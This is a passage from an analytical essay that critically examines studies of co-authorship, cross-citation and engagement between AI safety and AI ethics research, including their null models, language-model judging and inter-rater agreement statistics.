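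## The co-authorship study of 6,442 conference papers

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* comes closer to studying the two communities as groups of people, because they classified authors as well as papers. The paper came out in December 2025 and appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same field. That figure partly results from how they labelled researchers, and it measures co-authorship rather than citations.

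### From conference proceedings to two networks

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues. Four are general machine learning conferences, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety (FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, are missing because their proceedings had not yet reached the archives. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review, many later appear as conference papers, and finding the relevant ones would have meant following links between authors, which would distort a study of those links.

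They then drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", from surveys of each field, and kept papers that matched at least one. In a test on 225 papers of known type, the safety list matched 91% of safety papers and the ethics list 80% of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. So they added a second filter, asking a language model whether each paper's main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. This cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

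Each remaining paper received a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ all keyword matches

A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure safety", papers that score 0 are "pure ethics", and the rest are "mixed". Roytburg and Miller combined the scores of each author's papers and classified the authors in the same way. In the table below, the figures for authors with one paper are Roytburg and Miller's totals minus their figures for authors with two or more.

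| Label | Papers | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 8,401 (52.1%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| All | 6,442 | 16,126 | 4,564 |

Finally, they built two networks. The author network links two people who have written a paper together, and includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. The paper network links two papers that share an author.

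### Why they counted co-authors

Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because citations are noisy. They also argue that people who write a paper together engage fully with each other's research agendas, which isn't necessary to cite a paper. Their third reason was that AI research is very collaborative, with 3.2 authors for every paper in their collection, so co-authorship yields a dense network to analyse.

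They list the direction of citations as one of the difficulties. A citation runs from one paper to another, whereas co-authorship is mutual. But the accusation that AI safety researchers neglect ethics and social science has a direction too. If the two groups never wrote together, that would be equally good evidence that ethics researchers neglect safety.

### The results beside chance

Roytburg and Miller used both kinds of null model, shuffled labels and rewired links.

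| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between authors in the same field | 83.1% | about 51% (estimate) | – |
| Links between papers in the same field | 71.2% | about 52% (estimate) | – |
| Shortest cross-field paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Shortest cross-field paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
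| Cross-field pairs of authors within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | – |

The study reports that author homophily is statistically significant under both null models (p well below 0.01), but its table of homophily results doesn't include the values expected by chance. The two estimates above can be worked out from other figures in the table. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. If every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or cross-field, then for every 100 cross-field links there are about 277 safety–safety links and 214 ethics–ethics links. Safety authors would then hold 55% of the link ends, and random pairing would put 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, of links within a single field. The same calculation gives about 52% for papers.

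Both kinds of homophily are therefore well above chance. A standard way to express this is Newman's assortativity coefficient, one of the measures compared in *On the relationship between set-based and network-based measures of gender homophily* (2016). With two groups it is

(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the groups are completely separate. It comes to about 0.66 for authors and 0.40 for papers.

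The results on bridges are much weaker. A shortest path is the smallest chain of co-authors that connects two people, and Roytburg and Miller measured how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics run through the best-connected authors. The top 5% are on 88.1% of these paths, but they are also on 86.4% when the labels are random. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant (p < 0.05) but too small to matter. A few very well-connected researchers are on most of the shortest paths between any two groups of authors in this network, so the 88.1% figure doesn't show that safety and ethics are unusually dependent on a few people for their connection.

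Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors step by step, and wrote that connectivity fell far faster than in the null models. But in their table, the share of paths for the top 5% fell less in the real network than in either null model. After 200 removals, it had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links. For the top 1%, the share is zero after 100 removals in all three networks, presumably because those authors had already been removed.

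This table may count papers rather than authors. The abstract of the published version attributes over 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers. One per cent of 4,564 authors is 46 people, so removing the 50 best-connected authors should have reduced the figure for the top 1% to zero, yet the table gives 13.2% at that point. One per cent of 6,442 papers is 64, which would fit. Or the researchers may have ranked the top authors by something other than their number of links.

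In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of cross-field pairs are within five steps of each other, significantly below chance. The figure is 23.6% for safety–safety pairs but only 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given fellow ethics researcher, which is an odd pattern for two divided fields. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs (33.8%) and the average for within-field pairs (34.8%) is no longer significant.

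The 21.5% expected by chance is also puzzling. Shuffled labels should give roughly the average for all pairs, which would be about 18.5% if the network consisted of safety and ethics authors in the same proportions as the pure ones. The shuffle probably included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more co-authors. Giving them a "safety" or "ethics" label would raise the expected figure. If so, some of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% exists because pure authors publish less, rather than because the fields are divided.

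### Authors labelled by their own papers

The published definitions create a more basic problem for the homophily figure for authors. An author is pure safety only if all of their papers are pure safety, and pure ethics only if all of their papers are pure ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never share a paper, however willing researchers in the two fields are to collaborate, because that paper would need a score of both 1 and 0.

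In an invented example, Ana has written two safety papers, both with Ben, and Chloe has written two ethics papers, one of them with Ben. Ana is a pure safety author, Chloe is a pure ethics author, and Ben is mixed because he has two safety papers and one ethics paper.

Suppose Ana and Chloe write a paper together. If it matches only safety keywords, Chloe becomes a mixed author. If it matches only ethics keywords, Ana does, and if it matches both, they both do. They have done what Roytburg and Miller want more researchers to do, but the network still contains no link between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author.

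Everything therefore depends on what happens to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the author network. Before Ana and Chloe's joint paper, the three have two links, and there are three obvious ways to count them:

| Treatment of Ben | Ana–Ben | Ben–Chloe | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave mixed authors out | Dropped | Dropped | No links left; always 100% in a network that has some |
| Make "mixed" a third group | Different groups | Different groups | 0% |
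| Put him in the nearer field, safety | Same field | Different fields | 50% |

Roytburg and Miller's numbers fit the third treatment, although they describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which matches the first. The first treatment would have given 100%. With 277 safety–safety links, 214 ethics–ethics links and 100 cross-field links, the calculation above gives 83.1% same-field links, the figure they report. The formula also reproduces their other nine overall homophily figures, for both networks and with up to 400 authors removed, to within rounding. If mixed authors had formed a third group, the formula would almost certainly have failed for at least one figure. So they apparently assigned every mixed author to one side, either by score or by using the language model's classifications of the papers. The code they link to should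 show which method they used.

Assigning authors who publish in both fields to only one of them makes cross-field links possible, but still rare. Suppose Chloe writes one ethics paper alone and then two safety papers with Ana, a safety author. Chloe now has more safety papers than ethics papers, so she counts as a safety author. Her collaboration with Ana then counts as a link within safety, which makes the fields look more separate even though Chloe has worked in both.

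Roytburg and Miller exclude authors with only one paper, which helps here. Such authors take the label of their only paper, so two who wrote it together would always have matching labels. The effect is weaker for authors with two or three papers, but it remains.

### Why shuffling the labels does not help

Imagine a world with no communities at all, in which a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, regardless of who writes it. Every author writes three papers and takes the label of the majority. Consider two people who wrote a safety paper together and share no other paper. Each of them counts as a safety author unless both of their other papers are on ethics, so the probability is 3/4. The probability that their labels match is

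(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

If they share two of their three papers, it rises to 75%, but shuffling the labels among the authors would give about 50%. With enough authors, the test would show a highly significant preference for one's own field even if nobody had such a preference.

Shuffling fails because it breaks the link between an author's label and the papers that produced it. In the real data, each shared paper makes both of its authors more likely to get the same label, but in the shuffled data it does not. The real and shuffled data would therefore differ even if researchers chose their collaborators without regard to field. Shuffling is a sensible test in studies of gender homophily because an author's gender does not depend on what the author writes.

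Randomly rewiring the links also weakens the comparison, because it breaks up the groups that multi-author papers create. *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) points out that a co-authorship network is derived from a list of who wrote which paper, and shows that this derivation alone can produce clustering. A single paper with ten authors creates 45 links, all between people whom that paper pushes towards the same label. Rewiring therefore compares the observed network with one that ordinary multi-author papers would be unlikely to produce.

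A better null model would keep each paper's authors fixed, shuffle the topics among the papers, and then recompute every author's label. Another option is to label the two authors in each link using only the papers they did not write together. Either could be run on the existing data.

The observed 83.1% is higher than both coin-toss figures, so the labelling probably doesn't explain all of it. How much it explains depends on how many papers the authors wrote and how often the same people wrote together, and the published tables don't include either.

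### Better evidence of specialisation

The paper network is largely free of this problem. A paper's label depends on its own words, so one person can write a safety paper and an ethics paper, which would create a cross-field link. The 71.2% for papers is therefore better evidence than the 83.1% for authors. Roytburg and Miller say the paper figure is lower because a few bridging authors make the literature look more integrated than the people who write it. But it may be lower simply because the definitions build less agreement into paper labels.

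Of the links that touch a safety paper, 53.5% lead to an ethics paper. If links were random, the share would be about three-quarters, so authors tend to stay with one subject, but many publish on both. Prolific authors have a large influence on this network, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links and someone with two creates one.

The number of mixed authors also shows that these researchers specialise. If authors had drawn their papers at random from the collection, 59% of those with two papers and 81% of those with three would be mixed. The actual share among authors with two or more papers is 51%. About half have therefore worked in both fields or written something that uses the vocabulary of both. Some of this overlap is spurious, because the safety list includes words such as "testing" and "validation" that could easily appear in an ethics paper.

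The study doesn't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of fields, so we can't tell whether they are unusually far apart. Because most researchers write several papers on the same subject, one would expect homophily well above chance between computer vision and speech recognition too.

Many of the safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's study may have no connection with the community that critics accuse of insularity, because the study's definition of safety includes robustness, verification and all work on explainability. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of the study's papers in their own, more narrowly classified collection. They had classed 81.1% of the ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers as safety, with 31.0% classed as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. A researcher who makes image classifiers robust to noise and has never worked with an ethicist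 adds to the homophily figure just as an alignment researcher would.

### A result about people, reported as one about citations

Jha and colleagues call the study's result "citation homophily", although it measured co-authorship, and use it to argue that conferences should have separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. The mistake barely weakens their proposal, since co-authorship is reasonable evidence of shared expertise. They also describe the study's safety researchers as focused on preventing an AI takeover, which is hard to reconcile with Silva and Oduro's comparison. Bo and colleagues describe the study even less precisely, calling it a literature review.

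Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and did not count references. Mislabeling their 83.1% figure as "citation homophily" matters a great deal to the accusation against AI safety, because readers will conclude that more than four-fifths of references stay within the author's own field.

Their wording may have encouraged the confusion. When discussing the bridges, they write that "intellectual exchange" between the fields depends on a few central individuals, although they caution elsewhere against reading the result that way.

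They also acknowledge other limits. The sample of twelve conferences excludes journals, industry reports and influential preprints, and its 2020 start date excludes the work that founded both fields. Dividing safety from ethics differently could change the numbers, and the author network may not represent newcomers or people with a single relevant paper. More data of the same kind would not make up for the missing references. The smaller *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers and does not supply them either.

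## How often safety and ethics papers mention each other

Mentions have a direction, unlike co-authorship, so they can show which field mentions the other less often. In their study of what they call the "responsible AI divide", Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to check about 3,500 papers for any reference to the other field. They found none in 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers.

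The first version of the study, from March 2026, compared the topics of the two fields using titles and abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conceded in it that their methods could not fully capture how deeply a paper engages with the other field. The revision of October 2026 adds scores based on the full text. They come from GPT-6 Luna, a cheap language model that OpenAI released on 22 September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), so the scoring took place in the last few weeks before the revision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also softened their main recommendation, from calling work on shared problems the "most viable" way forward for the two fields to calling it one viable way among others.

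### The two corpora

The ethics corpus consists of all 1,775 papers that FAccT (942) and AIES (833) have published. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 safety papers by extending their earlier review of 383 papers with work from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. If the corpus includes all 383, the extension added about 1,400. They included preprints because safety researchers often release new work that way.

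The organisations range from AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI) and small alignment groups (Redwood Research) to policy institutes (RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI). They also include Meta, Google Research and Mila, which publish a lot of machine learning research with no particular connection to safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the inclusion criteria of their earlier review, but the safety corpus still seems to include some general machine learning papers. Their random examples from it include *Consistency Models*, about a faster way to generate images, and *Michelangelo*, a test of how well language models handle long texts. Critics of AI safety don't have such papers in mind, and each one that doesn't mention AI ethics raises the 60% figure.

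A paper's age has the same effect. Another of the random examples is a 2011 paper on making robots more robust, published seven years before either ethics conference existed.

The first version of the study also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", Lazar and Nelson's proposal to bring social science into safety research, because it was unclear what the term meant in practice. If that kept such papers out of the corpus, the safety sample is missing some of the papers most likely to mention AI ethics.

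Papers in the ethics corpus are labelled by conference, so a 2018 AIES paper on stopping reinforcement learning agents from behaving greedily counts as AI ethics. If that paper cited other work on how such agents behave, the model could have recorded a reference from ethics to safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they last retrieved papers on 9 July 2025, but their random examples include several from the October 2025 AIES proceedings, so at least part of the ethics corpus must be more recent.

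### A language model as judge

GPT-6 Luna received the title, abstract and full text of each paper, and a description of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could not find the full text of 19 papers, which left 3,536. For each paper, the model returned up to three short quotations, a few sentences of reasoning, a yes or no answer on whether the paper refers to the other field or its literature, and two scores from 1 to 4.

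| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses the other field | Stays within its own field's framing, or treats the other field only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Contains topics or techniques from both fields, but only in passing or as method |
| 3 | Makes the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields, a major thread | Argues explicitly that the two fields' concerns are connected |
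| 4 | Makes the other field's positions, or the relationship between the fields, its central topic | Builds a joint framing, method or proposal that serves both fields |

The two scores can come apart. A polemic against AI safety could get 4 for engagement and 1 for integration.

The instructions make it hard to score highly on either engagement or integration. An ethics paper about alignment scores 1 for engagement unless it addresses AI safety *as a field*, meaning its positions or its relationship to AI ethics. Combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique isn't enough for a 3 on integration, and neither is showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination. *FR-Train*, a method for training models that are both fair and robust, would probably score 1 for engagement and 2 for integration, although it draws on research from both fields. The scales therefore measure how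 much researchers discuss the two fields and the relationship between them, and are a poor guide to how much researchers use each other's ideas.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the scores to sort the papers into four modes of engagement:

| Mode | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Avoid the substance of the disagreement between the fields | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge the other field but pursue a separate agenda | 72 | 2.0% |
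| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and look for problems to work on together | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 | 0.9% |

### Disengaged papers that mention the other field

The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged include many that mention the other field. If 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field, that is roughly 710 and 440 papers, or 1,150 in all. Only 163 papers fall outside disengagement, so about 1,000 papers mention the other field and still count as disengaged, presumably because a passing mention is not enough to move a paper into another mode.

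Many of these thousand papers would fit the description of compartmentalized coexistence, in which researchers acknowledge the other side only rhetorically. Moving all of them to that category would raise coexistence from 2% to about 30% and reduce disengagement from 95.4% to about two-thirds. Both classifications are defensible, but their results differ so much that the 95.4% figure needs an explanation of what it includes.

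The name of the largest mode, disengagement, is also misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the substance of the tensions between the fields, but a score of 1 on both scales can't show that anyone refused. A researcher who wrote about mislabelled training data and had no reason to mention AI ethics would get the same score as one who had read FAccT's research and decided to ignore it.

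### What the asymmetry can show

The 15-point gap between the fields is too large to be explained by sampling error. With about 1,770 papers on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about three points. It is less clear whether the gap reflects how much attention researchers give each other.

Nobody counted references for these figures. The model answered yes or no, so a paper that names AI ethics once in its introduction counts the same as a paper with 40 references to FAccT. To see how little such an answer reveals about citation rates, suppose that every safety paper has 50 references and that each reference has a 1% chance of being to AI ethics. The probability that a paper has none is

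0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%

which is almost exactly the observed figure. For ethics papers, a chance of about 0.6% per reference would give the observed 75%. These are tiny shares, and the asymmetry amounts to a difference between one reference in 100 and one in 170 or so.

But real references come in clusters, because a researcher who cites one paper on fairness tends to cite several. If the 40% of safety papers that mention AI ethics each had ten references to it, those would make up 8% of all references, compared with 0.8% if each had only one. The mention data fit both cases and anything in between.

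Papers with longer bibliographies are also more likely to cite the other field at least once. If each reference has a 0.6% chance of being to the other field, a paper with 50 references has about a 26% chance of citing it, and a paper with 85 has about a 40% chance. If safety papers had that many more references than ethics papers, bibliography length would explain the whole asymmetry, with both groups citing each other at the same rate per reference.

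The results also depend on how the judge's instructions define the two fields. They list privacy and transparency among the typical subjects of AI ethics, and interpretability and robustness among those of AI safety. A safety paper on what language models memorise could therefore count as mentioning AI ethics because it cites privacy research, even if its authors don't think of that research as AI ethics. An ethics paper that cites a robustness test could likewise count as mentioning AI safety. The policy institutes in the safety corpus probably raise its rate of AI ethics mentions, since they write about regulation, while the general machine learning papers probably lower it.

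Even so, some 700 safety papers mention AI ethics, which counts against the claim that safety researchers never engage with it. Most of these papers are still classed as disengaged, which supports the weaker claim that safety researchers rarely engage in any depth, but so are most of the ethics papers that mention AI safety. The study doesn't measure how often ordinary machine learning papers mention AI ethics, so it's unclear whether 40% is low.

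### Do people agree with the judge?

To test the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the model's judgements with those of human raters on 272 papers. They reported the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Its formula has the same form as the assortativity coefficient used for the co-authorship network.

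Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all papers belong in one category. Suppose two raters sort 100 papers into "engaged" and "disengaged", each call 10 papers engaged, and agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who each picked 10 papers at random would agree on 82% on average (0.9² + 0.1²), because both would call most papers disengaged. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The raters agree on only five of the 15 papers that either of them called engaged. If they had each called half the papers engaged and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8.

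On the two four-point scales, kappa was at first 0.48 (moderate agreement) and 0.38 (fair). After the raters had read the model's reasons, it rose to 0.68 and 0.62 (both substantial). These labels follow a common convention from 1977, set out in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude*, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

The higher figures are not an independent test, since the raters changed their minds after seeing the model's reasoning. Some may have missed a paragraph on AI ethics while skimming a long paper, and were right to raise the score when the model quoted it. Others may have gone along with the model because its reasons were fluent, especially where the difference between a 2 and a 3 is a matter of taste. Both probably happened. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing raters the quotations without the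 scores or the reasoning, or by giving them equally fluent reasons for a score the model did *not* choose and seeing how many accept it. Until someone does this, 0.48 and 0.38 are the safer figures to quote. They are high enough to support a broad claim that deep engagement is rare, but too low to trust the label on any one paper.

These kappas measure agreement on the two scales, so they don't validate the yes-or-no answers behind the 60% and 75%. A mention is easier to recognise than a degree of engagement, which suggests that people would agree with the model more often on those answers. But the model's instructions for the yes-or-no question are a single line, without the examples given for the scales, and they don't define what counts as the other field's "literature".

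Repeating the scoring with the same model or a different one would be cheap. According to Franzen, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $0.50 per million output tokens. Assuming 15,000 tokens per paper, which is a guess, reading the whole collection would cost about $5. Someone could score the papers with ten models and report how much the percentages vary, though the more capable models would cost more.

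### How many engaged papers could the judge have missed?

The 272 papers included only 100 of the 3,373 papers in the disengaged group. If 3% of that group belonged in another mode, a random sample of 100 would include none of the misclassified papers about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%). So even if the sample contained no errors, the whole group could still contain about 100 misclassified papers. The limits below are for 95% confidence and treat the human raters as correct.

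| Misclassified papers in a sample of 100 | Best estimate for all 3,373 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 100 |
| 1 | 34 | about 157 |
| 2 | 67 | about 208 |

Any of these errors would change the overall disengagement rate only modestly. It would fall from 95.4% to 92.6% if 100 papers had been missed, and to 89.5% if 208 had. The errors would affect the rare modes much more, because those modes together contain only 163 papers. Another 100 would increase that number by more than half and could change which mode is the most common. Comparisons between the fields within those modes use even smaller groups.

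### Tone

The papers also differ in tone. Radical confrontation is more common in ethics papers, while compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging are more common in safety papers. Together with the mention data, this suggests that ethics researchers bring up AI safety less often than safety researchers bring up ethics, and are more likely to attack it when they discuss it at length.

The difference is between small groups, since only 32 papers are confrontational in all, and the label is harsh. Papers that treat the other field only as an opponent to discredit get the lowest integration score. A paper that takes up the other field's concerns but dismisses its approaches also scores low, however good its reasons. An ethicist who argued carefully that safety researchers neglect power and institutions could therefore be labelled confrontational along with someone who accused them of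 bad faith. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that confrontation can be productive, for example by exposing whose evidence counts as authoritative and who gets to decide what "real" safety research is. The complaint that safety researchers take ideas without credit is itself confrontational, so it is unsurprising that the field making it scores higher on confrontation.

Fewer than one paper in a hundred is openly confrontational, although the quarrel between the two camps has been prominent in the press and in policy debates. Most of the quarrel evidently takes place outside research papers.

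### Where the fields meet

To compare topics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made separate lists of the risks and remedies that each field studies. One of them then assigned every paper up to three categories from its own field's list, and repeated this with both lists. Topics overlap when a safety paper gets an ethics category or an ethics paper gets a safety category. The annotator saw only titles and abstracts, in random order. Because one person assigned all the categories, there is no measure of how often another reader would have agreed.

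The two fields overlap substantially. Researchers in both worry about systems that nobody can interpret, benchmarks that give inflated or misleading results, and weak governance, but they tend to want different things from the solutions. Ethics researchers value explanations because they help people hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers hope to use them to prevent the failure. When a system encounters data that differ from its training data, safety researchers ask how far its performance drops, and ethics researchers ask whether it remains fair.

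The two fields are most alike in their research on human values. Researchers in both try to find out what people prefer and to build systems that act accordingly, though they use different methods. This makes it a good place to look for rediscovered ideas. Differences in vocabulary could hide the connection, as they do in research on people interacting with AI. According to the first version of the study, safety researchers often classify that research as "multi-agent systems", with humans as some of the agents, so a search for shared terms would miss it.

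Methods divide the fields more sharply than topics do. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design or assessment, which safety researchers almost never do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, an active subject in AI safety. The near-absence of participatory methods in safety research is better evidence that safety researchers seldom *use* social science than any of the figures on how often papers mention it, though this finding rests on one person's reading of abstracts.

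### Safety abstracts are becoming more like ethics abstracts

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the abstracts in the safety and ethics corpora year by year, using SentenceBERT, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between the two sets of abstracts has risen over time.

To see which side had moved, they then averaged the numbers for all ethics papers into a typical ethics abstract and compared each year's safety papers with it. They also did this with the roles reversed. Safety papers came closer to the typical ethics abstract, but ethics papers did not move toward the typical safety abstract in the same way.

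The drift of safety abstracts towards ethics could mean that safety researchers are taking up questions that ethics researchers asked first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that recent convergence may instead come from scientists using AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike. If that were the only cause, ethics abstracts should also drift towards safety, unless safety researchers use the tools much more. Two further checks would be easy. A rise in similarity that began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 can't be due to ChatGPT, and if safety abstracts have also grown more similar to chemistry abstracts, the cause is probably style.

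The trend could also come from a change in subject matter, since safety researchers had more reason to write about effects on the public once people were using language models.

### Is disengagement a fault?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see benefits in disengagement as well as drawbacks. It lets researchers do technical work without first settling divisive moral questions, and may protect their funding from political polarisation. They also see value in keeping the communities separate, because each can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute.

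Their main objection to the separation is that it causes misunderstanding. When researchers don't discuss their differences, caricatures go unchallenged. Outsiders may assume that everyone in AI safety is a strong longtermist, someone who gives overriding weight to the far future, or that everyone in AI ethics denies that AI systems are capable. Governments then find it harder to get agreed advice on which risks to deal with first. Their other objection is that the two fields may study shared open problems, such as how to work out a machine's reasoning, in isolation and miss what the other has learned.

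The arguments on the two sides apply to different papers. A paper on label noise can leave out AI ethics without harm, and a paragraph about fairness added for politeness would not improve it. But a paper that proposes a way to learn human values without mentioning ethics researchers' years of work on how to elicit them has a real gap. The percentages for the whole corpus mix the two cases, so they can't show how many of the omissions are faults. The percentage of papers on shared topics that mention the other field would be more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated corpora and code, so others could compute it.

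The same data could help identify cases where one field rediscovers the other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention this danger, which they apply to both fields, when describing compartmentalized coexistence, where researchers share venues but talk past one another. They give no examples. One could search for pairs of papers, one from each field, that address the same problem and have similar abstracts, where the later paper never refers to the earlier field. Someone would then have to read each pair to see whether the later paper repeats an idea or only addresses the same subject.

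## Close readings of alignment papers for social theory

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some researchers have read alignment papers closely to find out what ideas about people and society the papers contain. These readings were not meant to find rediscovered ideas, but they give some evidence of whether safety researchers *use* social theory, which is hard to tell from a reference list or from a language model's grades for engagement.

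### What 94 papers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, asked what theory of human values underlies attempts to align AI with them. They started from four "seed" papers from research on training AI systems with human feedback, each cited more than 1,000 times. Two are *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The others are *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), both from Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists, also co-wrote three of the four.

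Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds. They discarded those that used the term only in passing, which left 94. Two of the five coders, all of whom were authors of the study, read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The questions included whether the paper defines values, whether it treats them as preferences that people reveal through behaviour or as principles, such as those in a human rights declaration, and whether its description of values is "thin" (purely a matter of calculation) or "thick" (set in a social context).

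| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between coders | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Doesn't say whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
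| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average 70%. They discussed some disagreements and left others unresolved. They don't claim to have built an objective survey, and they say the coders are not interchangeable.

The percentages may be shares of the coders' answers rather than of papers. Smart and colleagues write that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated a model's outputs, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not give it. If those 29 are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers had human raters, more than the whole sample. The numbers would fit if Smart and colleagues had counted answers, because two coders per paper would give 188 answers.

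On that assumption, and ignoring "not applicable" answers, we can break down the 79%. Both coders found no definition of values in about two-thirds of the papers, both found one in fewer than a tenth, and they disagreed about the remaining quarter. So most of the papers probably don't define values, but the true share could be anywhere from two-thirds to nine-tenths.

The choice of seeds limits the results more seriously. Every paper in the sample cites research on learning from human feedback, so it is unsurprising that most treat values as preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this for utility maximisation, which they describe as inherent in the method. The missing definitions are more informative, because the coders kept only papers that treat values as a central subject.

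Failing to define human values isn't always a fault. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values, so they have less need to define the term.

### Economics without economists

Smart and colleagues argue that alignment researchers rely heavily on one body of social theory, the economics of rational choice, and ignore others, above all anthropology. If they are right, most alignment papers do use social science, even though these results seem to show that alignment researchers neglect social theory. They didn't ask which disciplines each paper cites, so their claim about anthropology rests on their general reading.

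Christiano and colleagues show how a paper can use economics without citing it. In their experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the one they preferred. A program learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, R, and the AI system then trained to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

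P(A over B) = e^R_A ÷ (e^R_A + e^R_B)

If A has a total reward of 2 and B has 1, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 71%.

Christiano and colleagues credit their formula for human preferences to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and describe it as a special case of a choice rule from the mathematical psychologists Luce and Shepard. They build their method on this theory but don't examine it as a claim about people. The formula implies that if people prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, they prefer A to C by four to one. Whether people really choose this way is a question for psychologists. The reference list alone wouldn't show that the method uses psychology, because the list could have been the same if they had only mentioned Luce and Shepard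 as related work and used some other formula.

In its account of how the system is evaluated, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with more total reward. This closely resembles the standard economic assumption that people choose whatever gives them the most utility. A footnote adds that one of the paper's formulas leaves out discounting, as if people didn't care when things happen within a clip. Discounting is also a standard idea in economics, but neither passage cites an economist. A reader who knows economics will recognise both ideas, but someone counting references would miss them. The resemblance doesn't prove that the ideas came from economists, since reinforcement learning already had its own mathematics of reward.

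### Values, morals and culture in language research

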